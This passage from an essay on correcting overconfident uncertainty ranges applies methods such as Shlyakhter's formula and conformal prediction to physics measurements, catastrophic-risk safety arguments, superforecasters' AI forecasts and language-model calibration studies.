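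3. Multiply the new estimate's stated uncertainty by that number, and extend the range by the result on each side.

For the 79 pairs in Shlyakhter's particle set, the multiplier is the 76th-smallest deviation (0.95 × 80 = 76), which is the fourth largest. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its deviation is equally likely to take any of the 80 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 76 smallest. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so the method doesn't require choosing between an exponential and a power law.

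The guarantee holds on average across cases, so coverage may be well above 95% for easy estimates and well below it for hard ones. It also fails if the new case differs from the old ones in a way that matters, a weakness Shlyakhter's method shares. This is a problem for energy forecasts because technology, laws and the EIA's own models keep changing.

Conformal prediction also makes it obvious when the record is too short. For a 99% range, the position would be 0.99 × 80, which rounds up to 80, but there are only 79 deviations, so the method gives an infinitely wide range. A finite range requires at least 99 past cases at the 99% level and 999 at the 99.9% level. A fitted curve gives an answer with fewer cases, but that answer depends on the assumed shape of the tail, and Shlyakhter's curve failed in the tail.

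Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, also argue for heavy tails, but without relying on past records. They start, as Bukhvostov and Shlyakhter did, from the fact that the standard deviation is only an estimate. Suppose the true one is equally likely to be 20% larger or 20% smaller than stated. The chance of missing by more than five stated standard deviations is then about 27 times what the normal curve gives, because the larger possibility adds much more to the tail than the smaller one removes. The 20% is also an estimate, and allowing for errors in it thickens the tail further, and so on.

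The argument gives a good reason to distrust very small probabilities, but it doesn't determine how large they should be. That depends on how big the errors are at each level and how many levels the analyst includes. Taleb and Cirillo accept that analysts have to stop somewhere, and ask them to declare the choice as a judgement. Shlyakhter stopped after one level, because he treated his fitted value of u as exact.

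### Objections to widening

A uniform factor penalizes careful work, as Shlyakhter accepted, and it can also hide useful disagreements. Suppose two laboratories report 10.0 ± 0.1 and 10.5 ± 0.1. The results are 3.5 combined uncertainties apart, so somebody will probably look for a mistake. If both laboratories double their error bars, the gap is only 1.8 combined uncertainties and looks like ordinary scatter.

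The difficulty of estimating systematic errors explains why error bars are often wrong, but not why they are too narrow so much more often than too wide. Physicists who know this record and still calculate their error bars the old way are choosing to keep the bias. They could at least print the usual error bar with a note on how often such error bars have been too narrow.

*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis 2018) describes how physicists were already arguing about widening error bars in 1970. The experts who recommend values for the physical constants often discard results that conflict with the rest, which makes the remaining data look very consistent and the final error bar small. The astrophysicist Peter Bender wanted them to allow for having discarded the wrong result by giving a probability to each explanation of a conflict, including the possibility that all the error bars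 were too narrow, and averaging over the explanations. Barry Taylor, who had helped to produce a set of recommended values the year before, called expanding the errors "an admission of defeat". He wanted narrow error bars because they expose contradictions, which physicists investigate to find hidden faults.

Grégis thinks Taylor's position is reasonable when nothing urgent depends on the number. But someone testing drinking water or the strength of an aircraft wing has to act now, before other scientists find the mistake. Researchers and people who take risks need different ranges, and a scientist can publish both. Shlyakhter's rule that analysts should state the safety factor separately gives readers both ranges.

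People who know that their ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened them, and a standard factor would then widen them twice. One remedy is to write down a first range without correcting it, and then multiply its width by a fixed factor. In a 1969 study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, only about a third of the true values fell inside people's 50% ranges. On a normal curve, the middle third extends 0.43 standard deviations from the mean and the middle half extends 0.67, so the factor is about 1.6. For a quantity that can't be negative, it makes more sense to apply the factor on a logarithmic scale. A first range of 20 to 80, which is 40 divided or multiplied by 2, would become roughly 14 to 118.

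This works only if the first range hasn't already been corrected, and Alpert and Raiffa warned against simply telling people to widen their ranges, because people and questions vary too much. Physicists, at least, don't seem to have made the correction already. When Bailey looked only at measurements since 2000, the tails were no lighter in most fields. The main exception was the properties of stable particles.

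Widening error bars also works poorly when central estimates are consistently too high or too low. For example, Siegrist, Ferson and Finkel, in *Factoring out bias and overconfidence*, an unfinished draft, cite data in which doctors overestimated how long terminally ill patients would live by a factor of about five on average. Doubling the range on both sides would allow for even longer survival, although most patients die sooner than predicted. They propose adding the whole distribution of past errors to each new estimate, which moves the centre as well as widening the range. This also works for forecasters who never gave an error bar.

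Moving the centre of a forecast to correct for past bias helps only if the bias continues. When Kaack and colleagues did this with the EIA's projections, most became less accurate. The exceptions were coal production and household energy use. An analyst therefore needs a reason to expect the old bias to last, such as the EIA's rule of assuming that laws won't change.

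## Applying the correction to catastrophic risk estimates and AI forecasts

Shlyakhter's formula needs a middle estimate and a stated uncertainty, and some forecasts about AI have both. Someone may predict that an AI company will spend $35 million on computing to train its next model, with a range of $10 million to $70 million, or that a milestone will arrive in 2060, with a range of 2035 to 2120. The formula can widen either range. But a bare probability, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe, has no error bar to widen. If the probability was calculated from a range, as it was for the 150 cm rise in sea level, an analyst can widen that range and recalculate. Otherwise the analyst needs another way to allow for unsuspected errors.

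Nobody seems to have published an application of Shlyakhter's formula to AI or to human extinction, so the calculations with u below are new illustrations.

### When the forecast is a single probability

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

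P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. In the paper's example, that probability is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The risk from a flawed argument is therefore one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a better calculation that cut one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

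One in a thousand is not a high error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all got the scrutiny that the top ones get. Hospitals, where mistakes can kill, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most of those were rounding or copying errors, which seldom reverse a conclusion, so these rates are only a rough guide to P(not A).

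Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Before it opened, some people worried that it might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. The possibility of error would then add more risk than the calculated two in a billion, unless the chance of disaster given an error was below about one in 1.5 million.

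The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit, so correcting the flaw revealed no danger.

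The weak point of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because there is no record to estimate it from. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think it would be too bold to assume this without a further argument. This seems too cautious, because when a safety argument fails, its readers are roughly back where they were before they read it, and it is hard to see why they should then give a particle collision a one in 700 chance of destroying the Earth. They should worry more if the flaw is in the basic physics, because their other reasons for feeling safe probably depend on the same physics.

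Shlyakhter's method avoids this problem when there is a record of past predictions, because the misses show both how often errors happen and how much they matter. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. On a logarithmic scale, the result was 2.8 half-widths from the middle of their range. A collection of such cases could be used to estimate u for bomb yields, but there is no similar collection for the destruction of planets.

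One objection is that a flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the report's estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but when the starting figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that their own argument may be flawed too. They reply that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the weighted average of the two answers is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

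Some small probabilities are still trustworthy despite this argument. Ord and colleagues credit the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with observing that running a lottery requires people to get probabilities below one in a million right. But a lottery calculation is short, and thousands of draws have tested it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made by the LHC would cause a disaster. That figure has no similar record of tests, and it is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument.

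Independent arguments justify much more confidence than a smaller probability estimate does. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings gives three successive reasons to think the black holes would be harmless, and each still applies if the earlier ones fail. The analysis gives no probability, but if each reason had a one in a thousand chance of failing and they were fully independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They share some physics, so the true figure is higher.

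### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too large for this argument to change them much. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes them as "very far from tiny". Many of the best-documented estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups exchanged arguments throughout, but neither changed the other's mind much.

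Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, give the median forecasts of extinction caused by AI, counting any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The superforecasters put the chance at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, while the AI experts put it at 0.02% and 3%.

Suppose a superforecaster allows a 10% chance that their own reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the experts' figure is right. Their probability for 2030 then rises about 21-fold, from 0.0001% to 0.0021%, while their probability for 2100 less than doubles, to 0.64%. An expert who makes the same allowance for the superforecasters lowers their 2100 estimate from 3% to 2.7%. Allowing for errors in one's own reasoning can therefore raise or lower a probability, but it makes a dramatic difference only to tiny ones.

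It would be better to base the allowance on a record, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI extinction has no reference class because it is unlike any earlier event. The essay concedes that this is a matter of degree and that choosing a reference class always comes down to intuition. Still, an insurer has thousands of similar drivers to compare, while a forecaster of extinction has no earlier cases.

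A forecaster's record on other questions might serve as a substitute. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes when the organizers checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. So far, the record gives little reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate.

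### AI forecasts that came with ranges

Some of the tournament's other AI forecasts do give enough information to calculate x. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses the group medians of the forecasters' 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which give a middle estimate and a 90% range. On a normal curve, each end of a 90% range is 1.645 stated uncertainties from the middle. AI spending grows exponentially, so it makes sense to measure the errors as ratios, on a logarithmic scale.

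For example, the superforecasters' middle estimate for the most expensive training run by the end of 2030 was $100 million, and the upper end of their range was $250 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimates that the company xAI had already spent $500 million on training Grok 4 by July 2025. The deviation is therefore at least

x = 1.645 × ln(500/100) / ln(250/100) = 2.9

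The last three columns of the table give the chance of a miss at least this large, in either direction, on the normal curve and on Shlyakhter's curves for u = 1 and u = 3.

| Superforecasters' 2022 forecast | Middle (90% range) | Outcome | x | Normal | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run by end of 2024, share of hardware cost plus energy | $35M ($10M to $70M) | $50M | 0.8 | 40% | 61% | 74% |
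| The same, at cloud rental prices | $35M ($10M to $70M) | at least $191M | 4.0 | 0.006% | 4% | 22% |
| Most expensive training run by end of 2030 | $100M (upper end $250M) | at least $500M | 2.9 | 0.4% | 12% | 33% |
| Computing operations per dollar in 2024, in units of 10¹⁷ | 7 (3.6 to 15) | 42 (2023 estimate) | 3.9 | 0.01% | 5% | 23% |
| First AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% chance by July 2025 | July 2025 | 2.0 | 5% | 25% | 47% |

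The first two rows show how much depends on the definition of "cost". Epoch AI counts only the share of the hardware's cost that a training run uses up, plus energy, and puts Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The data site Voronoi reports $191 million for the same model, from Stanford University's *AI Index*, which used the price of renting the computers. The 2024 forecast was fine by one measure and terrible by the other. Forecasters still need to define the quantity they are predicting, even if they widen the range.

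For computing per dollar, the unsuspected error was plain. Hadshar reports that some forecasters started from outdated data, so they predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. The comparison is rough because the forecasts were of retail prices, which had to be converted into operations per dollar.

Some of these misses are close to impossible on the normal curve, unlucky with u = 1, and fairly ordinary with u = 3. There are too few cases to conclude that u for AI forecasts is between 1 and 3, and people write about forecasts partly because they went wrong. A forecast on the site Metaculus did much better. In *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, forecasters gave a 50% range of about $60 million to $214 million for one year, and the result was $178 million.

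The tournament misses also have a common cause. The superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad. If those outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000. If the misses all came from the same misjudgement about the speed of AI progress, that chance could be as high as 2.3%. Four misses of this kind may provide little more information about u than one.

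In every miss in the table, the superforecasters underestimated how much AI would improve or how much companies would spend on it. According to Hadshar, many of them took the current cost of training and multiplied it by a modest factor. This is a bias in the central estimate, so the first remedy is to move that estimate, as with doctors' predictions of survival.

It isn't obvious how far to move a forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025, twice the cost of Grok 4 on Epoch's measure. The tournament's forecasters were also much too optimistic about climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Applying a general rule that technology advances faster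 than forecast would have made those predictions even worse.

### Widening a forecast date

Tournament participants also estimated when a single AI system would pass a set of four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning a difficult Atari game quickly. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046.

With u = 1, a 90% range needs a safety factor of about 1.9. Applying this factor to calendar years would start the superforecasters' range in 2012, ten years before they made the forecast. Applying it instead to the logarithm of the number of years after 2022 gives a range from 2027 to about 2250. With u = 3, the same method gives a range from less than a year after the forecast to beyond the year 3300, which is too wide to be useful.

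Widening the range raises the chances of early and late arrival equally. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance to a date before 2035 and a 5% chance to one after 2120. With u = 1, both rise to about 17%. People who think AI is an urgent danger can cite the first increase, and people who think the worry is premature can cite the second. But the correction weakens the case for any plan that depends on one date being nearly certain.

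The early dates may still matter more for a particular decision. If a safety measure takes ten years to prepare, a rise from 5% to 17% in the chance of needing it soon is a good reason to start, regardless of how the chance of arrival after 2120 changes. The early dates matter more in this case because of the harm of being unprepared. Someone deciding whether to pay now for a measure that becomes useless after fifty years would care more about the late dates.

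### Ranges given by language models

AI language models now make forecasts themselves. Researchers can ask them hundreds of questions and check the answers immediately, so they have much more evidence about the models' overconfidence.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 AI models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search older news articles first. The share of ranges that contained the true answer ran from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shlyakhter's formula with u = 1 implies that 90% ranges contain the true answer about 67% of the time, so on this test the models were about as overconfident as the physicists he studied.

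The test may make the models look better than they are, since some of the questions were close to look-ups. One asked how many deaths officials had confirmed by October from a plane crash in June. Coverage was about 86% when a model made one search and 65% when it made five, probably because the questions that led to five searches were harder. Coverage was also much worse for very large numbers. The models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, but not wide enough.

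Coverage was far lower in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked language models for 95% ranges on population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, below the coverage of about 52% that even u = 3 implies. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer made no consistent difference.

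Asking a model for a higher confidence level may not help either. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, gave small models estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges covered 63% of the answers, and its 99% ranges covered 64%. The 90% ranges fit a u of about 1, and the 99% ranges fit a u of nearly 3. Shlyakhter's formula assumes that a 99% range is wider than a 90% range by the amount the normal curve requires, but this model barely changed its ranges, so u depends on which range one asks for.

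Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption, and it corrected coverage in both studies. Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions to calculate how much to add to each end of a range, then tested the adjustment on 500 others. Coverage rose to about 99%, the target level, and the ranges also scored much better on a measure that penalizes both width and misses. Hobor and colleagues multiplied the widths instead, and coverage came close to 95% in most cases. But they had at most about 30 questions for calculating each multiplier. With 30 questions, the method uses the largest normalized deviation at the 95% level, so one extreme answer can make every range enormous.

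The multiplier is also reliable only for the model and the kind of question whose track record was used to calculate it. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors, so an old multiplier may be too large for a new model. A multiplier that works for statistics about Germans could easily be too small for a forecast about 2040.
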